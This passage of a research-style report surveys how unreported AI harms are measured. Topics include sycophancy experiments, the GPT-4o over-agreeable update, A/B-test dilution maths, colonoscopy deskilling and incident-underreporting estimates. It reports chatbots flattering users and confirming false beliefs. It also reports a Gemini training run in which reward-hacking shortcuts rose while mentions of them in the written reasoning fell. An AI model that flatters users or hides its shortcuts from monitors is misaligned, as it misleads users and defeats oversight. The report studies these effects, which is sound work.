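Small errors also matter a lot when a harm is rare. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the classifier had wrongly rated just one in 3,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 500 of those cases would be false alarms. There were certainly missed cases too, since the first screening step lost slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations.

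The classifier's input was also limited to the transcript. If a user said that a former partner was following them, the classifier could assess whether Claude had agreed too readily, but not whether the claim was true. Potential reality distortion most often concerned what other people were thinking or feeling, which is especially hard to check.

Sharma and colleagues believe that their figures for actual distortions are probably lower bounds, because a user may recognise a mistake later and never tell the chatbot. This is a good reason to expect missed cases, but it doesn't rule out false alarms. They also studied each conversation separately, so they could not follow a user who became more dependent over several months. All the data came from one company's chatbot, and other chatbots behave differently and attract different people.

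The rated sample is also a flawed measure of change over time. The share of interactions with moderate or severe potential rose during the year it covers, with a sharp increase around June 2025. More people were discussing personal matters, but the share also rose within the riskiest topics, so the change in topics cannot fully explain the increase. The people giving ratings may also have changed. If a better model makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer users will submit ratings to complain about them, and emotional conversations will make up more of the sample even if they have become no more common overall.

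Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that transcripts alone can never establish psychological harm, because the same affectionate reply may be harmless to one user and damaging to another, depending on circumstances that the logs do not contain. They propose counting specific chatbot behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions, promising to agree with the user whatever happens, or presenting itself as better than human company. Their best detector uses a lightweight program to pick out suspicious replies and a language model to check them. On a test set labelled by a person, 86% of its detections were correct on average across eight behaviours, and it found 76% of the real examples.

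The researchers chose the test replies so that these behaviours were fairly common. The behaviours are rarer in ordinary replies, so a larger share of detections there would probably be wrong. Even a perfect detector would count only risky behaviour and not the resulting harm, just as a count of prescriptions for a dangerous drug doesn't show how many people it injured. Akpinar and colleagues accept this, and note that finding out what happened to users requires information from outside the logs, such as from a long-term trial.

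Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) point out in *Alignment Plausibility* that most monitoring of chatbots for psychological harm focuses on acute crises, especially suicide and self-harm, which are visible and expose developers to lawsuits. To catch slower harms such as growing dependency, they recommend following users' conversations over weeks and months, much as a supervisor regularly reviews a therapist's work. However, this would require companies to analyse people's most private conversations for longer.

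### Advice that takes the user's side

In an experiment, researchers control what the AI system does and can compare its effect on participants with what they noticed. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much.

The researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

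The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot was instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable for a randomly chosen half and as unreasonable for the rest.

On average, participants who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that judged the two versions by customer satisfaction would choose the agreeable one.

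According to a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants often called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about equally often whether or not the chatbot they used had been told to agree with them. Users therefore could not rely on their impressions of fairness to tell which chatbot they had used.

In another experiment, AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them and others that AI had. Participants trusted the replies less when they thought AI had written them, but the replies influenced their judgment just as much.

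The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot. They compared one that always approved with one that always disapproved, so some of the difference may be because the critical one made people feel guiltier than they should. Cheng and colleagues report that readers often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a fair neutral chatbot hard to design. Also, in the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault.

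The other two experiments partly avoid this second problem, because participants imagined themselves in conflicts where Reddit users had already judged the writer to be wrong. The effects were larger there. Agreeable replies raised participants' belief that they were right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault after an agreeable reply, compared with 75% after a critical one. The researchers did not follow participants afterwards to see whether real relationships suffered.

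### Slower work that felt faster

How long a task took is much less open to argument than whether someone should have apologised. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For nearly every task, the researchers decided at random, with even odds, whether the programmer could use AI.

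| Change in working time when programmers could use AI | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers thought that AI had reduced the time to 80 minutes, but AI had increased it to 119. They had recorded the time for each task themselves, so their own figures contradicted their overall impression. Only 16 people took part, so the measured effect is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time.

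The programmers could easily have missed this because they did each task only once, with or without AI, and never found out how long the alternative would have taken. Each completed about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, too few to reveal a difference of 19%. Doctors had the same difficulty noticing the additional heart attacks among patients who took rofecoxib. Researchers detected both effects once they combined many people's records and had a suitable comparison.

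The result is out of date as a description of AI's effect on programmers. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR believes that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026.

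The same problem could affect any experiment on unnoticed harm. People who believe, rightly or wrongly, that a tool helps them are reluctant to join a study that might take it away. Those who do take part may differ from ordinary users in exactly what the researchers want to measure.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time per task. The survey and the second experiment covered different people and kinds of work, so the gap between their results does not show how much respondents exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR suspects, but is not sure, that its staff answered more carefully because they knew about the first experiment.

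Losing 19 minutes is a minor harm, and some programmers might accept it if AI made the work more pleasant. But the first experiment shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether an AI tool speeds them up or slows them down, in work they have done for years. Asking the programmers whether the tool had slowed them down would have produced almost no reports.

### Writing assistants that change opinions

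AI can also change what people think about an issue while helping them write about it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions they expressed in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

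*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments, with a total of 2,582 people, and looks more closely at whether participants noticed being influenced. They wrote about public issues while an assistant offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's position, and most noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that most participants described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced. The only available figure for the size of the change, about half a point on a five-point scale, comes from a news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

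The suggestions influenced participants more when they appeared during writing than when participants read the same views as ordinary text. One explanation is that people work the suggested arguments into their own sentences and then treat those arguments as their own. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which examines how people write with such assistants, notes that earlier studies found the assistants also made people's writing more positive in tone and changed how they described themselves.

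Warning participants about the bias did not reduce its influence, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. So a label saying that an assistant may be biased would probably not prevent the effect. It might not produce many reports either, since a user who reads the label but finds the suggestions balanced would see no reason to report them.

Researchers could measure this influence because they had a comparison group. If people who wrote with the assistant hold different views on average from similar people who wrote without it, the assistant probably caused the difference, even though no individual can tell how much their own views have changed. In ordinary use, everyone may have the same assistant, which would leave no comparison group.

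### When nobody regrets the effect

Someone could reply that many of these effects are not harms. People are often glad to let others decide for them. If a man asks a chatbot to write a difficult letter to his brother, sends it and remains happy with the result, an outsider who calls this a harm may be imposing different values. On this view, high ratings show what people want, and an effect that a person never regrets reflects their preference.

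Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the good ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. They consider deference disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that conflict with the person's own values. They do not treat deference itself as disempowerment, because children defer to their parents and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority.

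A belief can be checked against facts, however the person feels about it. The programmers were satisfied with AI, but it did not make them faster. A user who cuts off a sister because a chatbot agreed that she was a government agent may be content with the decision, but only because the user believes something untrue. That contentment is weak evidence of what the user would have wanted had they known the truth.

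A false belief alone does not establish harm, because some false beliefs do no damage. The case is stronger if the person also lost something, such as money, a job or a relationship. Such losses appear in the summaries of Claude conversations, but Sharma and colleagues did not count them separately, so the 0.048% of conversations with signs of false beliefs does not measure how often users were seriously harmed.

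When no fact can settle the matter, researchers can contact people later and ask whether they would make the same choice again. Sharma and colleagues recommend user interviews, studies that span many conversations and randomised trials. A follow-up would identify people who came to regret a decision but never told the chatbot. It would also test the objection that users were simply exercising a preference, since people who were doing so should still be content months later.

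Studies of regret also need a comparison group, because people often regret messages they wrote themselves. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to write difficult letters with or without AI, and six months later 12% of the AI group and 9% of the other group regret what they sent. The researchers could then attribute only 3 percentage points of the regret to AI. Without the comparison group, they would attribute the whole 12% to AI, including regret over sensible letters that received an angry reply.

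A deeper problem with follow-up is that the influence may have changed the standard by which people judge it. Someone who still believes in a conspiracy will not regret having acted on it. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, participants kept their changed opinions even after the researchers told them about the bias. They may have considered and accepted the arguments, or they may have been unable to undo the influence. It would be hard to determine which from an interview.

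Researchers can measure how users are doing instead of asking them about regret. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to users' psychological health or well-being. This suggests that good ratings are a poor substitute for measuring outcomes, although a lack of benefit is not a harm.

The objection also leaves out people other than the user. In the experiments on agreeable advice, part of the harm fell on the other person in the conflict, who became less likely to receive an apology. If a user falsely accuses a neighbour of stalking, the neighbour is worse off even if the user enjoyed the conversation with the chatbot. These people could report the harm themselves, but only if they knew that a chatbot was involved.

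The objection is strongest for changes of opinion on questions such as the death penalty, where there may be no factual error, no later regret and no identifiable victim. Critics can still argue that the assistant influenced people without their knowledge or consent. Others will reply that newspapers and friends do this all the time. Researchers who count unrecognised harms could report changes of opinion separately from false beliefs that led somebody to lose money or a relationship. Readers who don't consider the changes of opinion harmful could then still use the figures for false beliefs.

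## Product metrics and outcome audits: harms that averages hide

A company that runs a chatbot can look for harms without waiting for users to report them. It can give a new version to some users and compare them with the rest, much as researchers did in the experiments on writing assistants. Companies usually judge such a comparison by an average, such as the share of replies that users liked. That average can hold steady or even improve while the product harms some users.

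### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several checks the company ran on the update and explains why it released the update anyway.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
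| Safety evaluations | Mostly malicious use, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Expert testing | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test (a trial of the new version with a small share of users) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
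| Test for sycophancy | – | No such test was part of the process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The company also had not asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy. It went ahead with the release because the figures were good, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

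The A/B test was a weak check partly because it measured user approval, which the training had also rewarded. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their replies on several reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then used the same kind of rating, so a model trained to win approval should do well on it whether or not its advice is good.

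The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching early use and feedback, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

Users noticed the change and complained within days, so the harm was not fully silent. The case is better evidence of a weakness in the metrics, which missed a fault that was obvious to many people as soon as they used the product. If the update had flattered only a small group of vulnerable users, it might have passed the same checks and stayed in place much longer. OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice while the update was live.

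OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as sycophancy and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be slight.

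In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That change would still miss false beliefs that users remain happy with.

### How an average dilutes a harm

When a change affects only some users, the effect on the average is:

change in average = share of users affected × change among those users

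Suppose an update harms 0.15% of users, whose satisfaction falls from 80% to 30%, while everyone else's stays at 80%. The average falls by 0.0015 × 50, or 0.075 percentage points, to 79.925%.

To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ in an A/B test, the number of users needed in each arm (those with the old version and those with the new one) is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

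The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. In this example, n is about 4.5 million. The table shows how quickly n grows as the affected group shrinks, assuming satisfaction within the group always falls from 80% to 30%.

| Share of users affected | Fall in the average (percentage points) | Users needed in each arm |
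|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 101,000 |
| 0.15% | 0.075 | 4.5 million |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 1 billion |

Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. A share of 0.15% is therefore realistic for a serious problem among chatbot users, although the estimate does not measure harm from any update.

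Averaging over messages can dilute a problem further. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a harm occurred only in those messages, an average over messages would dilute it seven times more than an average over users. The required sample grows with the square of the dilution, so a test would need about 49 times as many messages as users.

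A company as large as OpenAI could run a test with 4.5 million people in each arm. The two arms together would have been less than 2% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. But even a statistically significant fall of 0.075 points would look trivial on a chart, and a slight improvement for everyone else could outweigh it. If the other 99.85% of users became 0.1 points more satisfied, the average would still rise by about 0.025 points.

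The average also rises if the affected users like what is harming them, as many Claude users did when the chatbot confirmed their false beliefs. If their satisfaction rises from 80% to 90%, the overall average goes up by 0.015 points. A larger test would only make the company more confident that the update was an improvement.

The benefits of safety features can be just as hard to see in overall preferences. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary conversations worse, but a company that chose features by average preference would have no reason to keep them.

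### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Analysts can sometimes find a hidden harm by splitting the results by group, but only if they measure the right outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited software that American health-care organisations used to select patients for extra support. The software ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The software therefore understated Black patients' needs.

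The software was designed to predict costs, and it did so about as accurately for Black patients as for white patients. An audit that checked those predictions separately by race would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' illnesses and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

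The patients had almost no chance of discovering this themselves, because people who are never offered extra care do not see other people's scores and may not know the programme exists. The audit used records from one large hospital between 2013 and 2015, so its figures do not describe current software. Obermeyer and colleagues also worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

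### Colonoscopies without AI

Following the same professionals over time can reveal another kind of hidden harm. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors who regularly used such a system became worse at finding growths without it.

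Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the date determined whether it was used. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

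A patient whose doctor misses an adenoma doesn't know about it and has nothing to report. Doctors are also unlikely to notice a fall in their own detection rates. Each doctor performed an average of 34 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, so a 6-point fall would mean finding adenomas in about two fewer patients. As with the extra heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib, the pattern becomes visible only in pooled records.

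The study does not establish that AI caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The association with AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They could not fully adjust for why patients were examined, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

Workload is another possible explanation. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done without AI. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal changes or a wider trend could have contributed. The review found no other study with direct evidence of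 such deskilling.

Detection rates over the same months at similar centres without AI would help distinguish between these explanations. The harm to patients is also uncertain, because the average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was almost the same in both periods.

A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

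| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding figure in the Polish study was 0.69, below that interval. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different growths, but it suggests that these experienced doctors had no lasting decline as large as the one in Poland.

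Both results could be correct, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors work without AI again. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, though the doctors may have improved with practice over that time.

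If the Polish effect is real, it could also distort trials of AI. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrived, and now find them in 28% with AI and 22% without it. A trial comparing the two groups would show a 6-percentage-point benefit from AI, even though detection with AI is no better than before and detection without it is worse. Budzyń and two colleagues raised this possibility in a reply to letters about their study, but stressed that their work was meant to generate hypotheses.

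In one of those letters, published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who practise one task less may be putting more effort into others, and that this need not be harmful. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. A hospital that tracked only one combined rate could miss a decline on days without AI if results improved on days with it.

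### Fewer mentions, more shortcuts

A measure can also improve because the behaviour has become harder to see. AI models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score without properly completing the task. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look there for signs of a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives a recent example from Google, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well during a training run.

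According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of terms related to shortcuts fell by 61% over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting the terms alone would have made the problem appear to shrink by more than half.

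If both measures are reliable, there were about three times as many shortcuts per mention by the end as at the start (1.26 ÷ 0.39 = 3.2). An analyst still using the original ratio would have estimated less than a third of the true total. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline in mentions. The experiment was small, was not part of any model Google released, and did not measure how often AI harms users.

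### Small groups, false alarms and missing data

Someone has to choose which subgroups to audit. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that developers test their systems as if every user were a typical adult, and so miss harms to children and older people. They propose separate tests for six stages of life. They also say that slow harms such as dependency need monitoring after release, and cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for such monitoring.

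Splitting the data leaves fewer people in each group. Of the 13 doctors in the Norwegian study, six found polyps less often after using AI than before, five more often and two about equally often. One experienced doctor's detection rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. The steady average could hide real losses and gains, but neither of these changes was statistically significant, even though both doctors examined more than 130 patients across the two periods. If a doctor's true rate stayed at 30% and they saw 100 patients in each period, chance alone could easily move the measured rate by 10 points.

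Dividing the data too finely can also hide a harm that a larger group would reveal. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, imagine a hospital that uses AI for three kinds of summary. Staff occasionally flag missing information in each kind, but the pattern becomes clear only when an analyst combines all three and sees that the errors occur with very long records. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the hospital expects two errors a month in each kind of summary and finds five in each. For any one kind, at least five errors would occur by chance in about one month in 19. Together, the three kinds have 15 errors where six were expected, and a total at least that high would occur by chance in about one month in 700.

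Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If an analyst tests 20 independent groups for an effect that does not exist, each at a 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Separately testing every combination of six age bands, two sexes, ten countries and five topics would involve 600 groups and produce about 30 false alarms.

A stricter threshold reduces this problem but requires more data. With 20 groups, the analyst could require, in each group, a result that would occur by chance only 0.25% of the time. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below 5% but nearly doubles the number of users needed in each group. Or the analyst can treat the first result as a lead and recheck only that group in new data, which delays any response to a real harm.

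Companies may also lack the data to form the groups. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and white patients because the hospital had recorded their race. European law gives special protection to data about ethnicity and health, and American rules generally prevent lenders from asking applicants about their race, with exceptions such as mortgages. These rules protect people from misuse of their data but make discrimination harder to discover.

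A chatbot company could try to infer from earlier conversations which users are vulnerable, and even an inaccurate guess would help. In the earlier illustration, suppose a program correctly flags 80% of the 0.15% of users whom the update would harm, and wrongly flags 0.6% of everyone else. Only about one in six flagged users would be vulnerable, but satisfaction among flagged users would fall by about 8 points. An A/B test could detect that drop with about 57,000 users in each arm instead of 4.5 million. To run the test, the company would have to search the past conversations of about 114,000 people for signs of vulnerability, and it would still need a measure other than satisfaction for users who liked what was harming them.

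## Estimates of how much AI incident collection misses

Drug-safety researchers calculate underreporting rates by searching hospital records for drug reactions and checking which ones reached the regulator. Nobody has done this for AI incidents as a whole. Anyone who wants to estimate the total has to borrow a rate from another field, extrapolate from how much people use AI, or infer the number of missing cases from the overlap between incomplete lists.

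### Borrowing the multiplier from drug safety

The quickest estimate multiplies a database's yearly incident count by an underreporting factor from drug safety. For 2025, the research group Cybernews found 346 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) in January 2026, according to Voice&Data (2026), while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 and notes that the totals for past years keep changing. The table applies the median and the middle half of the underreporting rates that Hazell and Shakir found for drug reactions.

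| Underreporting rate | Multiplier | Total from 346 | Total from 362 | Share of incidents the AIID would hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 5.6 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 18% |
| 94% | 16.7 | 5,800 | 6,000 | 6% |
| 98% | 50 | 17,300 | 18,100 | 2% |

The lowest total assumes that AI incidents reach the AIID about as often as drug reactions reached regulators in the quarter of studies with the highest reporting rates. The middle total assumes the rate in a typical study, and the highest assumes a rate about as low as in the bottom quarter. All three also assume that each entry describes one real harm, although some entries come from general articles covering thousands of harms.

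The range from 1,900 to 18,100 incidents reflects how much drug studies differ from one another and is not a margin of error. The underreporting rate for AI could lie far outside the range in those studies. A rate of 99.9% would give 362,000 incidents.

The choice of database affects the estimate as much as the choice of rate. By January 2026, the OECD's monitor was recording an average of 326 incidents a month, or about 3,900 a year. At 94% underreporting, that implies 65,000 incidents a year, eleven times the total implied by the AIID at the same rate. The two databases define an incident slightly differently, but not enough to explain the gap, so the same rate is unlikely to be right for both.

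A separate count of fraud provides a check on the multiplier. Cybernews classified 132 of the 346 incidents as fraud, and applying the median multiplier gives 2,200 cases worldwide. But Mengesha and colleagues report that in 2025 the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, and these cover just one country and one type of fraud. If about 5% of victims complained, as in the American fraud surveys, there would have been about 88,000 victims.

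That last figure is probably too high. The surveys behind it date from 2005 to 2017. The people in the FBI's figures lost an average of about $144,000 each, which makes them more likely to complain than a typical fraud victim. A complaint that mentions AI also doesn't prove that the fraudster used it, while a single AIID entry can cover a scam with many victims. The drug multiplier still looks too small here, because the FBI already holds twice as many complaints as the estimated total.

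A survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey also suggests that the AIID misses many incidents. In the survey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in 2025. Of these, 29% had one or two incidents and 50% had three to five. Among 1,000 organisations like those surveyed, 80 would therefore have had at least 80 × (0.29 × 1 + 0.50 × 3), or about 143 incidents in total, even if the remaining 21% of the 80 had none. At that rate, about 2,500 organisations would match the AIID's worldwide total. The respondents may use AI more than most businesses do, and some may have counted faults that hurt nobody.

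### Working from exposure: chatbots and self-harm

An exposure-based estimate starts with AI use and doesn't require incident reports. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues multiplied the number of Americans who use chatbots each week by the share who discuss suicide and by the share of those conversations that get a bad response.

ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and 850 million in December. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 18% of them were American, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the figure up to cover other chatbots. This gave an estimate of 243 million weekly chatbot users in the United States by December.

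The second quantity comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For the third, Mengesha and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's test results that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired responses in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

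The table below reproduces the sum, assuming that weekly American users rose in a straight line from 72 million in January (300 million × 18%, divided by a 75% share of traffic) to 243 million in December.

| Part of 2025 | Average weekly US users | Conversations about suicide | Undesired share | Undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–July | 119 million | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
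| August–September | 189 million | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December | 228 million | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| Whole year | 158 million | 12.3 million | 33% | 4.1 million |

This agrees with the published estimate of about 4 million. Nearly 80% of the total comes from the first seven months, when GPT-4o was the default model, so the total depends mostly on the 60% figure for GPT-4o.

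That figure is almost certainly too high for ordinary use. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. On more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated grading scored the October version of GPT-5 at 91% and the August version at 77%. These scores imply failure rates of 9% and 23%, close to the 8% and 20% that Mengesha and colleagues applied to every conversation about suicide in the country.

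OpenAI has not published the failure rate in ordinary use. If it was a tenth of the assumed rate throughout, the total for 2025 would be about 400,000.

The 60% is also hard to reconcile with another OpenAI result. Clinicians who compared the models' answers found 52% fewer undesired ones from the October model than from GPT-4o. If the October model failed 9% of the time, GPT-4o would have failed about 19% of the time, which would cut the 2025 total to 1.9 million. The clinicians judged a different set of answers, so this is only a rough check. They also agreed with one another on only 71–77% of the answers they rated, so what counts as undesired is debatable.

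The 0.15% figure has its own weaknesses. OpenAI calls it an initial estimate and explains that a program can find most cases of something so rare only if it also produces some false alarms. If the program wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the users who showed no such signs, two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. Mengesha and colleagues also applied the figure, which was published in October 2025, to two full years. They counted one conversation per user per week, although some users have several and others continue the same one for weeks.

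For 2025, the AIID holds six individual cases and the OECD monitor holds three, once duplicates and general articles are removed. Comparing the AIID's six cases with the 4 million bad chatbot responses doesn't show what share of incidents the database misses, because the six are cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Most people who receive a bad response do not go on to hurt themselves, and some who do would have done so anyway.

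To calculate an underreporting rate, researchers would need to know how often an undesired response leads to an injury. If one in 10,000 did, there would have been 400 injuries in 2025, and the underreporting rate would be 98.5%, assuming all six AIID entries were injuries. At one in 100,000, there would have been 40 injuries and an underreporting rate of 85%. At one in a million, there would have been four injuries, fewer than the six entries in the database. No available study shows which of these injury rates is closest.

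### Estimating from overlapping lists

Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two or more incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals: they catch some, tag them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have tags. As *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains, disease researchers treat each surveillance system as a catch, and a case that appears on both lists as a tagged animal. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ cases and share m of them, the estimated total is:

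N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a regulator has a list of 200 people refused credit by a faulty scoring model, a debt charity has a list of 150, and 30 people are on both. The regulator has found 30 of the charity's 150 cases, or 20%. If the charity's clients are a fair sample of everyone affected, the regulator's 200 people are also 20% of the total, so the total is 1,000. The two lists name 320 different people, so 680 are on neither.

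*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four conditions for using the formula. Being on one list must not change a case's chance of being on the other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. Researchers must correctly identify which cases appear on both lists, and the population must not change during the study period.

*Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) used the method to estimate how many people American police killed in 2015. *The Guardian*'s list, collected from news reports, had 1,086 deaths that fitted the official definition, and the government's death statistics had 523. The two lists shared 487 deaths, so the estimated total was 1,086 × 523 / 487, or about 1,166. By that estimate, the newspaper had found 93% of the deaths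 and the government 45%.

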